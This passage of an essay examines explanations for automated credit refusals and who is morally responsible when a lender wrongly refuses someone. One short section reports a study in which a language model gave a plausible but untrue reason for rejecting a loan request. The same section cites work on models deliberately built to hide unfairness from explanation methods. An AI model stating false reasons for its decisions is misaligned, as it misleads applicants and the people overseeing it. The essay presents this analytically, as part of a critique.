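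Finally, the bank could explain why it has the rule: "We ask for a current income because most borrowers repay out of income." This explanation is the most useful to him because it shows that the bank treats income as a sign that someone can repay. He can then answer that his severance pay will cover the instalments until his pension starts. Without the explanation, he might conclude that the bank doesn't lend to people without a job.

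A simple formula shows how the first three kinds come apart. Kim and Routledge (2022), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, describe a score that multiplies each of an applicant's characteristics *x* by a weight *β* and adds up the results:

score = *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *β*ₖ*x*ₖ

A general explanation of a scoring model lists the factors with the largest weights, while an explanation of a single decision lists those with the largest product of weight and applicant's value. The two lists can differ because a factor with a modest weight can decide the outcome if the applicant's value for it is extreme.

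The factor that contributed most to a refusal is not always the one the applicant can most easily change. Suppose a score uses only income, with a weight of 0.8, and the age of the applicant's oldest credit account, with a weight of 0.4, both measured in standard deviations from the average. A young applicant has an income of −0.25 and a credit age of −2, so income contributes −0.2 and credit age −0.8. Her score is −1.0, and the lender requires at least −0.6. Income has the larger weight, but credit age lowered her score more. She could still pass without any change in credit age by raising her income to 0.25, just above average.

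### Knowing enough to object

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, derives the right from an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. This is the ability to put one's interests to the people who make the rules, to plan one's behaviour around the rules, and to get mistakes corrected. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy within powerful institutions they cannot avoid.
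2. Institutions threaten that interest when nobody outside them can understand their rules.
3. Explanations protect the interest better than the alternatives do.
4. Institutions can provide them at a tolerable cost.
5. People therefore have a right to them.

Vredenburgh illustrates the harm of unexplained decisions with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the police arrest Josef K. without telling him the charge. He can't obey rules he doesn't know or contest the verdict. Although nobody has to borrow, the comparison may still apply to lending, because Vredenburgh also counts an institution as unavoidable if it distributes goods that people can hardly do without. This fits mortgages better than store cards, and she accepts that the right to an explanation lapses when little is at stake.

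She supports the third premise with the case of Kyle Behm, an American who applied for several low-skilled jobs and was rejected for all of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm's father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint, but most applicants don't have a father who could do this. A bare result may be evidence that something has gone wrong, but people who don't know why the test is supposed to matter can seldom tell what. The man with the severance pay would have learned just as little from the red light in the German bank.

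The fourth premise faces a dilemma. A short explanation may leave out what the applicant needs, while a detailed one costs the lender a lot and may baffle the applicant. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions describe their rules in broad terms and that applicants have free expert help. She cites an Australian system that accused people of welfare fraud and wrongly sent debt notices to many seasonal workers, because it treated yearly income as if it had been earned evenly through the year. Once campaigners had publicised this method, people could contest their notices without knowing how the system had handled their own files.

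The same remedy would probably have worked for the man with the severance pay, whose bank also made a crude assumption about income. Debt counsellors could supply the expert help, and they might notice the same fault across many clients. Vredenburgh adds that explanations should be more personal where credit matters more to people's lives, and can be less personal where lenders use a variety of scoring models. By that standard, American mortgage applicants have a strong claim to personal explanations, because the same Fannie Mae software assesses most of the loans the company buys. She concedes that an explanation achieves little without a way to appeal.

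### Consent and trust

Kim and Routledge start from the applicant's agreement to hand over personal data. Someone who consents to surgery can learn beforehand roughly what the surgeon will do. A person who gives data to a company that uses machine learning often can't, because the company itself may not know what its model will infer or how it will later use the data. Their argument has two premises:

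1. Consent to such uses is incomplete unless the company gives people grounds to trust it.
2. A company's readiness to explain its decisions afterwards provides those grounds in a way that nothing else does.

Kim and Routledge conclude that consent requires a right to an explanation after the decision. Anyone the company has harmed or wronged is owed a "remedial" explanation of what happened and who should put it right. Anyone whose data the company uses is owed an "updating" explanation, so that they can decide whether to go on trusting the company.

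Their main example is the Apple Card, which Apple launched with the bank Goldman Sachs in 2019. Jamie Hansson received a credit limit one-twentieth of her husband's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. A customer service representative blamed the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs said it did not base decisions on gender. Neither reply gave her anything she could check, whether or not sex had influenced her limit.

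The argument fits lending less well than Vredenburgh's. Kim and Routledge accept that the right loses much of its basis wherever a company doesn't need consent, and lenders often have other legal grounds for using an applicant's data, such as a contract that requires it. Consent is also not very free when a family needs a mortgage and every lender asks for the same data. The second premise is too strong as well, since an independent audit might give applicants as good a reason for trust as a promise to explain. Still, the argument supports the idea, which Vredenburgh's doesn't stress, that a lender should commit before anyone applies to explaining its decisions.

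### Consideration before the refusal

A lender could explain everything and still treat an applicant badly. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, imagine a judge who decides on bail by tossing a coin and says so. The judge has still wronged the defendant, whose claims deserved a proper hearing. On their view, decision-makers owe people "due consideration", a way of deciding that responds properly to each person's moral claims.

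Part of this duty is to consider the available evidence. Grant and colleagues describe a defendant with a long criminal record, whom an accurate risk model rates as dangerous. His neurologist testifies that his crimes were caused by a brain tumour, which surgeons have since removed. The model has no input for this, and a judge who followed the score would treat him unfairly, however rarely the model errs on average. The man with the severance pay has the same complaint, because an adviser who had seen his severance agreement and still followed the red light would have ignored available evidence.

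Grant and colleagues focus on "black box" systems, whose rules even experts cannot readily state. If nobody knows a system's rules, nobody can tell which evidence it ignores or whether it relies on facts it should not use. A summary of its usual behaviour may not help. Grant and colleagues imagine a system that rates anyone called Aloysius as highly dangerous, a rule that would apply so rarely that no general description would include it. This is a problem for Vredenburgh's proposal, because a broad description of the rules could be accurate for nearly everyone but wrong for the person who asked.

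But the German bank's system ignored the severance pay even though managers had written its rules and the rules were open to inspection. That openness helped only because an adviser could see why the light was red and knew that the reason did not fit the applicant. The duty also covers only readily available evidence, so a bank can avoid receiving other evidence by offering an online form with no space for it. To close this gap, the duty would have to include asking applicants whether there is anything else the bank should know.

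### Rationalisation, gaming and trade secrets

One objection is that these arguments demand more of software than of people. Grant and colleagues acknowledge research suggesting that people have poor insight into how they reach decisions, and people may also hide their real reasons. A loan officer who distrusts an applicant's accent might sincerely cite an unstable job. Grant and colleagues reply that lenders have a third option, an interpretable model, whose rules are simple enough for people to read. They cite research in which such models often predict about as well as black boxes and better than experts. The objection is a good reason not to assume that people give the real reasons for their decisions, but it does not reduce what the applicant is owed.

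Lenders also worry that applicants will game any rule they learn about. If a lender reveals that it counts recent credit applications, people may space them out without becoming safer borrowers. Vredenburgh would tell people what generally helps borrowers to repay, so that those who follow the advice do become safer. That works for advice such as paying off debt, but a person might follow it and be refused again because the model relies on another factor, so applicants still need to know which factors the lender uses. The risk of gaming is a better reason for withholding exact weights and cut-offs than for withholding the factors.

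The lender may also regard its model as a trade secret. Lui and colleagues want British banks to disclose both their criteria and the weights, and report public support for this in their surveys. Kim and Routledge point out that a list of thousands of weights would expose the lender's model and tell an applicant very little. They think disclosing the five or ten most important factors could be enough. This would protect most of what a competitor would want to copy, but a researcher looking for hidden discrimination would need access to the model itself.

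Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want are difficult, perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Outcomes are the better test of a lender's overall record, but they don't show an individual applicant what to correct, and a lender has no repayment outcomes for most of the people it refuses. Her objection also applies less to the question of why a rule exists, because the lender's managers can answer that without extracting anything from the model.

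### What lenders must disclose

American law is more detailed. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of Regulation B, normally requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A refusal must include specific reasons or a statement that the applicant can ask for them within 60 days. The lender must give the principal reasons, and it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards.

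The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if its connection with repayment is unclear. If it refuses someone automatically because of a single fact, it must name that fact. When a person makes the decision, the reasons must come from what that person reviewed in the file. If the software passes a file in a grey band to an officer who then refuses it, the reasons must come from both stages.

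These rules require only one of the four kinds of explanation, the factors that counted in the case. A lender need not say how or why a factor worked against the applicant, so a notice may list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. Under these rules, the man with the severance pay might have received a notice that gave "current employment income" as the reason. He would have known which part of his file to look at, but not whether other money could count in place of employment income.

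The Bureau issued two circulars on these notices. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that a lender could not excuse a missing reason by pointing to the complexity of its model. The 2023 circular warned lenders against ticking a reason on the Bureau's sample form that did not reflect the real one. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both among the documents withdrawn on 12 May 2025. Lenders no longer have a clear statement of how the regulator reads the rule, and they may fear enforcement less. But the rule and the commentary on accurate reasons still stand, and neither contains an exception for machine learning.

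In the EU, the GDPR gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), usually called the Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment, settled much of what this phrase means. A mobile phone operator had refused CK a €10-a-month contract after the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet assessed her automatically. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer law blog, notes that her credit score was good.

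The CJEU held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Sending a complicated formula would not be enough, because few people could follow it. The company might meet the duty by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. The explanation must also allow the person to challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

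Dun & Bradstreet had relied on an Austrian provision that generally denied access where it would endanger a trade secret, but the court rejected such a blanket exclusion. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a company that claims a trade secret must take the matter to the data protection authority or a court, which will weigh both sides' interests.

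The European right goes further than the American one because it requires an account of how the data led to the result. But it covers only automated decisions, which, under the SCHUFA judgment, include credit scores that lenders rely on heavily. An applicant whose file an officer has actually assessed may have to rely on other rules, whereas Regulation B covers refusals by both people and software.

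Neither law gives the individual applicant a right to hear why a rule is justified. Vredenburgh notes that American discrimination law can require a justification once statistics show a troubling pattern. In credit, the effects test imposed this requirement until the Bureau abolished the test.

### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

A lender that uses a simple scorecard can find its reasons for a refusal in the formula, but one that uses a complex model may need a separate tool to find them. Vredenburgh describes one method, which is to build a simpler model that imitates the complex one and test whether their outputs match on new cases.

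Suppose the complex model refuses 200 of 1,000 applicants, and the simple one gives the same answer in 950 cases. If the complex model refused 40 of the other 50 applicants and the simple one would have approved them, the simple model contains no reason for one in five of the refusals. Software that always prints the applicant's weakest factor would still give these applicants a reason, such as low income. Even when both models refuse an applicant, they may do so because of different factors. An applicant who was told her income was too low could spend a year raising it, then be refused again for the reason nobody had told her.

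Language models make plausible reasons even easier to produce. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, a model rejected only the casually worded version of a loan request but gave the holiday as its reason, even though the holiday was the same in both versions. If a lender gives a language model the applicant's file and the result and asks it to write the refusal letter, the letter may be fluent and fit the file without describing what the scoring model did.

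Attribution methods are an improvement because they analyse the actual model. They divide its output among its inputs, usually by measuring how the output changes when each input is altered or removed. A common version uses Shapley values, which average an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose a model adds 20 points of risk only if an applicant has both a new job and a new address. The method assigns 10 points to each. This division is fair, but it does not show that changing either one would remove all 20 points.

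The reasons given also depend on whom the applicant is compared with. Under Regulation B's commentary, a lender using a scorecard may choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. In this invented example, the pass mark is 60 points.

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
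|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 11 | 22 |
| Existing debt | 12 | 12 | 21 |
| Length of credit history | 6 | 13 | 14 |
| Recent credit applications | 5 | 10 | 11 |
| Payment record | 17 | 15 | 18 |
| Total | 50 | 61 | 86 |

Compared with those who only just passed, her two largest shortfalls are in credit history (7 points) and recent applications (5). Compared with everyone, her largest are in income (12) and debt (9). A lender that gave two reasons could therefore tell her either to wait and apply for credit less often, or to earn more and pay off her debts. Either pair of reasons would be accurate, and longer lists would overlap more. But a lender free to choose its method can also choose the reasons that are least awkward for it.

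Models can also be deliberately built to conceal unfairness, and Vredenburgh cites 2020 work by Dimanov and colleagues on models whose unfairness is hidden from several explanation methods at once. Grant and colleagues observe that existing tools have important limitations and take considerable resources to use well. They hold that a lender should either make its system's rules clear enough to check or not use the system for such decisions.

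Current attribution methods therefore make it less likely that a notice will list a factor the model never used, but they don't guarantee that it lists the most important ones. A lender can test a notice by changing the stated factors to the values of a typical approved applicant and running the model again. If the result is still a refusal, the notice has probably left something out. The man with the severance pay would have needed a different check, because any of these tools would have correctly identified his missing income, but none could have reported his severance, which the form never asked about.

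## Whether anyone is morally responsible for a wrong refusal

Suppose the man with the severance pay applies online, where no adviser can help him, and the bank refuses the loan, so he loses the flat he wanted to buy. He could easily have kept up the payments. A year later he learns that the bank's software had recorded him as having no income, and he asks who is responsible.

An applicant who asks who is responsible for a wrong refusal could be asking four different things. He may want to know who caused the refusal, which includes anyone whose work contributed to it, such as the employee who programmed the income rule. He may want to know who deserves blame, meaning whom it would be fair to resent or criticise. He may want to know who owes him an answer, meaning an account of what they did and why. Or he may want to know who owes him repair, such as an apology, a new decision or compensation.

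The person who caused a wrong refusal, the person who deserves blame for it and the person who owes the applicant an answer may be different people. A programmer who worked on the system helped to cause the refusal, but she may deserve no blame if she carefully did what her managers asked. A head of lending who joined the bank last month did nothing to cause it, but may still owe the applicant an answer and a second look at his application. Legal liability is a separate matter, since a court can order a company to pay even when nobody there did anything morally wrong.

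### When blame is fair

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame: control and knowledge. According to Goetze's *Mind the Gap* (2022), a person is to blame for a harm they caused only if they had some control over whether it happened and knew, or should have known, that their actions could result in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists freedom to act as a separate condition, because we tend to excuse people who had no other choice. A loan officer whose bank forbids her to override a red light has this excuse for the refusal, but not for failing to tell anyone that the rule was wrong.

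Philosophers disagree about when a person "should have known". Suppose the employee who wrote the income rule never thought about early retirees. Goetze contrasts two views of such ignorance. On Michael Zimmerman's view, it excuses her unless it results from an earlier act she knew to be wrong, such as skipping a test she knew she ought to run. George Sher holds that people can be to blame without ever realising that they were doing wrong, if their ignorance comes from their own attitudes and habits of mind, so she may be to blame if she overlooked early retirees because she is careless about people unlike herself. Many faults in lending software probably begin with an oversight of this kind, so the choice between the two views affects how often anyone is to blame.

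### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) argues that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody meets these conditions. With ordinary products, he points out, we know whom to hold responsible. If someone burns down their house with a candle that worked normally, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias then imagines a lift in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had adjusted its own settings since it left the factory, so nobody there could have predicted or prevented the delay.

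The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can know what it will do.
2. A machine that learns will sometimes do things that neither its makers nor its users could have predicted or prevented.
3. Nobody is therefore responsible for those actions.
4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
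5. Society will therefore face a responsibility gap: harms for which blame seems due but nobody meets the conditions for it.

The German bank's rule-based system does not fit this argument, because Matthias accepts that people can inspect and correct explicit rules, and that a conventional program's errors are its programmer's. To test the argument on the severance case, suppose the bank replaces its rules with a neural network trained on past loans. Few of the earlier borrowers lived on severance pay, and the network has learned to treat people whose salary has stopped as likely to default.

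The developer chose the training data and tested the network, which predicted well on average. She could not have foreseen its estimate for this man, but she could have foreseen that it would be unreliable for applicants unlike those in the data. If she didn't warn the bank about this, she deserves some blame. Matthias allows for this when he notes that a manufacturer who hides the dangers of a lift that learns might be responsible for selling it, which is different from being responsible for a particular delay.

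The credit bureau is easier to clear of responsibility. The man had always paid his debts and the bureau gave him a good score, so it did not contribute to the refusal.

The manager who set the cut-off controlled how much risk the bank would accept and knew that some sound applicants would be refused. But she had no influence over the faulty estimate that put this man on the wrong side of it. The loan officer was not involved in the online application. If the man had gone to a branch, an officer without authority to overrule a red light would have had little control either. An officer who had that authority, read his severance agreement and still refused him would have met both conditions, so there would be no responsibility gap.

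The board approved the network after seeing good test results, and decided that staff did not need to review clear refusals. It had more control than anyone over whether the man's application could be reviewed, but it knew nothing about him. Each of these people has some excuse for this refusal, though the developer and the board also made choices that the man could fairly criticise.

### Gaps without learning machines

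Matthias's gap concerns blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) calls this the "culpability gap" and distinguishes three others. In a moral accountability gap, people can no longer explain their decisions to one another, as when a loan officer cannot tell a customer, or even a colleague, why the system refused a loan. A public accountability gap arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. This would apply to a state that automated its own student loans, but not normally to a private bank. An active responsibility gap arises when people who design or use a system do not realise that preventing its harms is their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it.

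The active responsibility gap may matter most in the severance case. IT staff could think managers decide which kinds of income count, while managers think IT staff check whether the form works. If nobody thinks it is their job to ask whom the form leaves out, the mistake will continue even though everyone does their assigned work.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that gaps in blame existed before learning machines, because large organisations have long divided decisions among so many people that none seems to be at fault. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, poor testing, a badly designed interface and a weak response to accident reports all played a part,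 and the researchers who analysed the accidents found it hard to blame any one person. The German bank could therefore have a gap in blame even though its rules are simple enough for anyone to read.

According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, responsibility gaps give staff less reason to take care, make victims less likely to get compensation, and leave people with no proper target for their anger, which may tempt them to find a scapegoat. These are good reasons to care about such gaps, but they don't show that someone is to blame for every harm.

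### Risks that managers chose

Matthias discusses a program, similar to a credit cut-off, that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer but more likely to raise false alarms, which can cause patients great distress and expense. Matthias argues that the programmer is not responsible for a false alarm, because he did the best he could and society accepted the program's known limits for the sake of its benefits.

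A lender also chooses which kind of error to make more often. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, the manager could not have named the people who would be wrongly refused, but she knew there would be about 160. She had enough knowledge and control to be responsible for the number of wrong refusals she accepted. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge because it cannot rule out an error in a particular case. But a company that sells heaters knowing that one in a thousand will catch fire cannot excuse itself by saying that it didn't know whose house would burn.

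The two cases also differ in who is harmed. False alarms and missed cancers both harm patients, so the designers chose between two harms to the same people. A wrong refusal mainly hurts the applicant, while a wrong approval costs the lender money and can also hurt the borrower. A lender that sets its cut-off to maximise profit can't defend it simply by saying, as Matthias does for the programmer, that it chose the less harmful error.

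Philosophers often trace responsibility back to an earlier choice. *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* (Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, 2023) gives the example of a drunk driver who has lost control of the car by the time it crashes. We blame the driver for the crash because the driver freely chose to drink. But drinking before driving is wrong, whereas a lender has to set a cut-off somewhere. Tracing a wrong refusal back to the manager therefore shows who chose the risk, but whether she deserves blame depends on whether the cut-off was defensible.

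It also covers only the errors she had reason to expect. She accepted that the bank would turn away some people whose risk really was high, but not that the software would mistake a solvent man for one without an income. So this reply to Matthias is strong for ordinary wrong refusals and weaker for the severance case.

### More responsible people than anyone can question

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the problem is that too many people are responsible, not too few. Kiener uses "responsible" to mean owing an answer for a harm. A person owes an answer, on this account, if they caused or contributed to the harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong.

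The argument starts from a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous of him to call the death bad luck and say it had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an acknowledgement of his part and an assurance that he was driving with care, and they are entitled to ask for both. Kiener infers that people can owe an answer without being at fault, because this best explains what the driver ought to do. The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees. He holds that the driver is not answerable, since the accident does not reflect his judgement.

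Kiener's account would make many people answerable for the German bank's refusal. The man would have got the loan if the form had included severance pay, if the income rule had allowed for savings, or if an employee had looked at clear refusals. Each of these choices was necessary for the refusal, but none was enough by itself. Kiener holds that everyone who contributed in this way owes an answer, although the obligation may be stronger for those who contributed more.

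Suppose instead that the man also had a bureau score low enough to trigger a refusal by itself. The people behind the score and the people behind the income rule would then each have done enough to cause the refusal, and neither group could excuse itself by blaming the other. Kiener quotes Zimmerman's remark that "responsibility may be multiplied", meaning that it does not shrink as more people share it.

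The man cannot realistically question every manager, programmer, tester and supervisor, but questioning only a few would be arbitrary and unfair. Kiener suggests that someone in a suitable position could volunteer, giving the man permission to demand an answer from that person. Before anyone applies, a bank could name a senior employee who agrees to answer for its automated refusals.

Kiener assumes that everyone involved in developing and using AI has an obligation to guard against the harms it normally risks. That is plausible for car crashes, which nobody wants. But a lender knowingly refuses some people who would repay, and it is not obvious that its staff must guard against every such refusal. Their obligation is more plausibly to make sure the bank doesn't misread an applicant's circumstances. Kiener's account therefore fits the severance case better than the case of the woman who missed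 four car payments, whose 25 per cent risk the lender estimated correctly.

A critic could also object that answering for a refusal is not the same as being to blame for it, so the gap in blame remains. Kiener replies that a fair system of answering to one another might leave no need for blame, except where an inquiry finds that someone was at fault. Such a system would probably satisfy the man with the severance pay if the answer came with a new decision. It would be much less satisfying to a woman whom an officer had refused because of her race, but in her case the inquiry would find the officer at fault.

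### Owing a response without fault

Goetze accepts that often nobody is to blame for what an autonomous system does, but argues that its makers must still respond. For example, if a child angrily pours gravy into a cousin's lap, we expect the parents to apologise and help clean up, and we would think less of them if they only told the child off, as a stranger might. The parents didn't pour the gravy, but they brought up the child, and nobody can say exactly where their influence ends. Goetze calls this connection "moral entanglement".

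Developers are entangled with their software in a similar way. Even when a model learns its own formula, developers choose the data and decide when training has succeeded. They therefore ought to apologise for the harm the model does, explain what happened, help to put things right and prevent it from happening again. Goetze thinks these duties often fall most clearly on computing professionals, who are best placed to foresee and correct faults. Nyholm and Lang similarly argue that doctors may use AI systems whose workings nobody can follow, provided the people involved volunteer to take some responsibility for harms that are not their fault.

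In lending, however, the developer can correct the software but usually can't grant the loan. She may work for a supplier and never learn the applicant's name. The man needs a response from someone at the bank who can reopen his case, and an apology from the developer would be a poor substitute. Goetze's explanation of how much people owe is also questionable, because it makes entanglement stronger the more important the connection is to a person's identity. A developer whose work is central to her identity would then owe the man more than a colleague who did the same job for the salary, though they contributed equally to his refusal. A person's role and ability to help seem better grounds for the duty than how much the job means to them.

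### Whether the bank itself is responsible

The bank is the obvious party to correct a wrong refusal, whoever contributed to it. But some philosophers deny that organisations can be morally responsible. Mainz and colleagues cite Johannes Himmelreich, who holds that groups, like computer programs, are agents that can form beliefs and act but cannot be responsible for what they do. A company does not feel guilt, and the shareholders or customers who pay for its fines may have had no say in the matter.

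However, a bank can meet the conditions for blame even when none of its employees does. Suppose advisers have spent years processing early retirees by hand because they know the rule doesn't work for them. The advisers cannot change the rule, and the managers who could have never heard of the problem. The bank as a whole has both the knowledge and the control, and it is at fault for having no way to get what the advisers know to the managers. It can also do most of what we want from someone who accepts blame, including admitting the mistake, compensating the man and changing its rule.

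This need not excuse the people who run the bank. Someone chose not to collect advisers' complaints, and whoever was supposed to collect them may deserve blame. Matthias also looked beyond individual programmers when he told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple. The strongest reason for treating a bank as responsible is that it keeps the records, the money and the power to lend when employees leave. This reason is practical as well as moral.

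### A person who knows the system's reasons

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that blame can be traced to developers or buyers often enough. Their example is April, a Black woman whom a company's automated hiring system ranks last, perhaps because of her race and sex. The many people who built and bought the system may have been unable to foresee this result, or may have chosen the least biased system available. In that case none of them has done anything wrong, although April has suffered discrimination.

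Baum and colleagues give two reasons for wanting someone to be responsible. People who can expect blame will take more care, and April should be able to demand that a person admit the wrong and make amends. They compare her with a woman harmed by a natural disaster, who has no one to blame. If the responsibility gap remains, April has no one to blame either, yet it seems that she should.

One proposed solution is to have the system only advise a person, who makes the final decision. That person also needs to know why the system made its recommendation, because people can be blamed only if they know what they are doing. On this view, someone who flips a light switch and, through a freak combination of circumstances, electrocutes a neighbour is not directly responsible for the harm. Similarly, a recruiter who follows a ranking given without reasons may not know that he is discriminating.

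A loan officer who sees only a red light can't tell what is wrong with the system's recommendation. If the screen also shows the reason "no current income" and the applicant has given her his severance agreement, she can see that the reason doesn't apply to him. If she has the authority to approve the loan and still refuses, she is responsible for the mistake. Without that authority, she would lack control over the decision, and without the agreement, she would lack the fact she needs to spot the mistake. Knowing the system's reason is therefore necessary for her to be responsible here, but not sufficient.

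Putting loan officers back in charge so that someone can be blamed for a wrong refusal could also lead to more wrong refusals. In the example of 10,000 applicants, the officers wrongly refused 900 people, 270 more than the model did. Baum and colleagues accept that a responsibility gap may be tolerable where the stakes are very low or where an automated system, such as a self-driving car, is clearly safer than one with a person involved. Lending decisions seldom need to be as fast as a car's, so a lender could let the model approve people and reserve its officers' time for disputed refusals.

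### Whether a gap can be welcome

Mainz and colleagues argue that there is something good about a responsibility gap. They assume that such gaps exist and imagine a government that must choose between officials and an AI system to decide who gets financial aid. Both would make the same number and kinds of mistakes. Their argument has three steps:

1. Being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer.
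2. If officials decide, some of them will be responsible for wrongly denying people aid, but if the system decides, nobody will be.
3. There is therefore some reason to prefer the system.

Wrongdoing harms wrongdoers partly through punishment and guilt, but Mainz and colleagues think it is bad for them even if nobody ever finds out. They ask us to imagine a parent whose daughter has died in a fight with another woman. One of the women wrongly started the fight, and the other was defending herself. The parent would hope that the daughter had not started it, although whether she did can no longer affect her. This suggests that we want people we care about not to be wrongdoers, whatever the consequences for them.

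The argument differs from John Danaher's claim that machines could spare people the distress of choosing between conflicting moral duties. A loan officer who has to refuse a family she likes might welcome that relief. Mainz and colleagues think their reason would hold even for an official who felt no distress, but they stress that other considerations may outweigh it.

For an applicant, the exchange looks one-sided because the benefit goes to the bank's staff. If the error rates are equal, he is just as likely to be wrongly refused, and he loses the chance to hold someone responsible. The argument is also weaker for lending than for welfare, because the state owes aid to people who qualify, whereas a bank usually owes nobody a loan. An officer who honestly refuses someone who would have repaid has usually done nothing wrong, so using a machine would not save her from wrongdoing.

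Sometimes a bank can protect its staff without leaving the applicant worse off in this way. Mainz and colleagues mention officials who make mistakes because they have poor information, and who suffer more for it than they deserve. A bank could give its staff better information. It could also automate the decision and name someone to answer for it, so that no clerk has to bear the blame but the applicant can still find out what happened. A responsibility gap is therefore worth welcoming, at most, when it removes only blame and someone still has to answer for the decision.

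### Blaming the software

Goetze argues that the automated system that refused the loan cannot be responsible, because current systems have no intentions or desires and don't respond to moral reasons. Blaming them would be like the Persian king Xerxes having the sea whipped for its bad weather. The roboticist Thomas Hellström has suggested that a system that learns from rewards and penalties might respond to something like praise and blame. Goetze replies that retraining a model is closer to retraining a dangerous dog, which we do to change its behaviour, without treating it as a member of the moral community who ought to have known better.

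Whether an automated system can properly be blamed is less clear-cut than it was when Goetze wrote in 2022, because language models can discuss moral reasons and change their answers when someone objects. But a model can write a convincing apology without caring about the applicant, so the apology is weak evidence that the model can properly be blamed. The scoring models that most lenders use can't apologize at all, because they produce only a number.

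People may still blame machines for wrong refusals. *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) traces many disputes about gaps to a disagreement about whether being responsible makes it right to hold someone responsible, or whether our practice of holding people responsible is what makes them so. On the second view, widespread blame of machines could seem to make machines responsible. But Oimann and Tollon note that it would be absurd to conclude that young children were morally responsible just because most people began to blame them. Defenders of the second view usually add that blame must be fitting, and it is hard to see how blaming a credit score could be fitting.

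Even if the machine were responsible, the bank would be too. If two people each do enough to cause a harm, neither can use the other's guilt as an excuse, and the same would hold for a person and a machine. The man who was wrongly refused would also gain little from blaming the software, which has no money to compensate him and cannot reverse the bank's policy.

### The price of a cut-off and a defect

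The woman who missed four car payments and the man with the severance pay might both have repaid, but their refusals went wrong in different ways. The software had the woman's record right, and her refusal was an expected error for a lender that does not accept a 25 per cent risk of default. If anyone is at fault, it is whoever set the cut-off, and only if the cut-off was indefensible. The lender owes her its reasons, but it can't owe her a loan merely because she would have repaid, because three in four people like her would have the same claim and nobody can identify them in advance.

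Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument by the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller that some harms can be tolerated even though nobody is at fault. Society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took proper precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept AI failures on similar terms if the makers reduced the risk as far as is technically feasible and kept it low for each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care for AI involves. A lender also doesn't reduce wrong refusals as far as it can, since it could refuse fewer people by accepting less profit, so it still has to justify its cut-off.

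The severance case involves a defect, because the bank was wrong about the man's ability to pay. Whether anyone is to blame depends on whether someone could have found the defect with reasonable effort. The first early retiree to get a red light may have been the victim of an honest oversight. But once an adviser has reported the problem to the managers who could correct it, they are to blame for the next refusal if they leave the rule in place. The defect would be harder to find in a neural network, but the bank could still look for it by testing invented applicants with unusual incomes or by having staff examine a sample of refusals.

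Some cases fall between the two kinds. In the example of groups A and B, bank-account data would have shown that half of the 200 people refused in group A had a risk of only 10 per cent. On the same profit and loss figures, lending to those 100 people would have brought in €22,000, so the data would have been worth buying for all 200 at any price below €110 per applicant. The lender can hardly call the loss of the 90 sound applicants an unavoidable result of caution if the data cost €5 per applicant, but failing to buy the data is much easier to excuse if the price was €500.

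Careful testing will still miss some defects, and Matthias may be right that nobody is to blame for a refusal caused by one of them. But the bank would still owe the applicant an explanation and a new decision, because its reason for refusing him was false, whether or not anyone could have known it.

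## How automation shifts blame

Even when someone at a bank is to blame for a wrong refusal, that person may avoid the blame. The bank could tell the man with the severance pay that the computer had decided, without mentioning the managers who chose the income rule. Or, instead of holding those managers responsible, it could discipline a loan officer who signed the refusal but had no power to prevent it.

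### Hiding a choice behind a system

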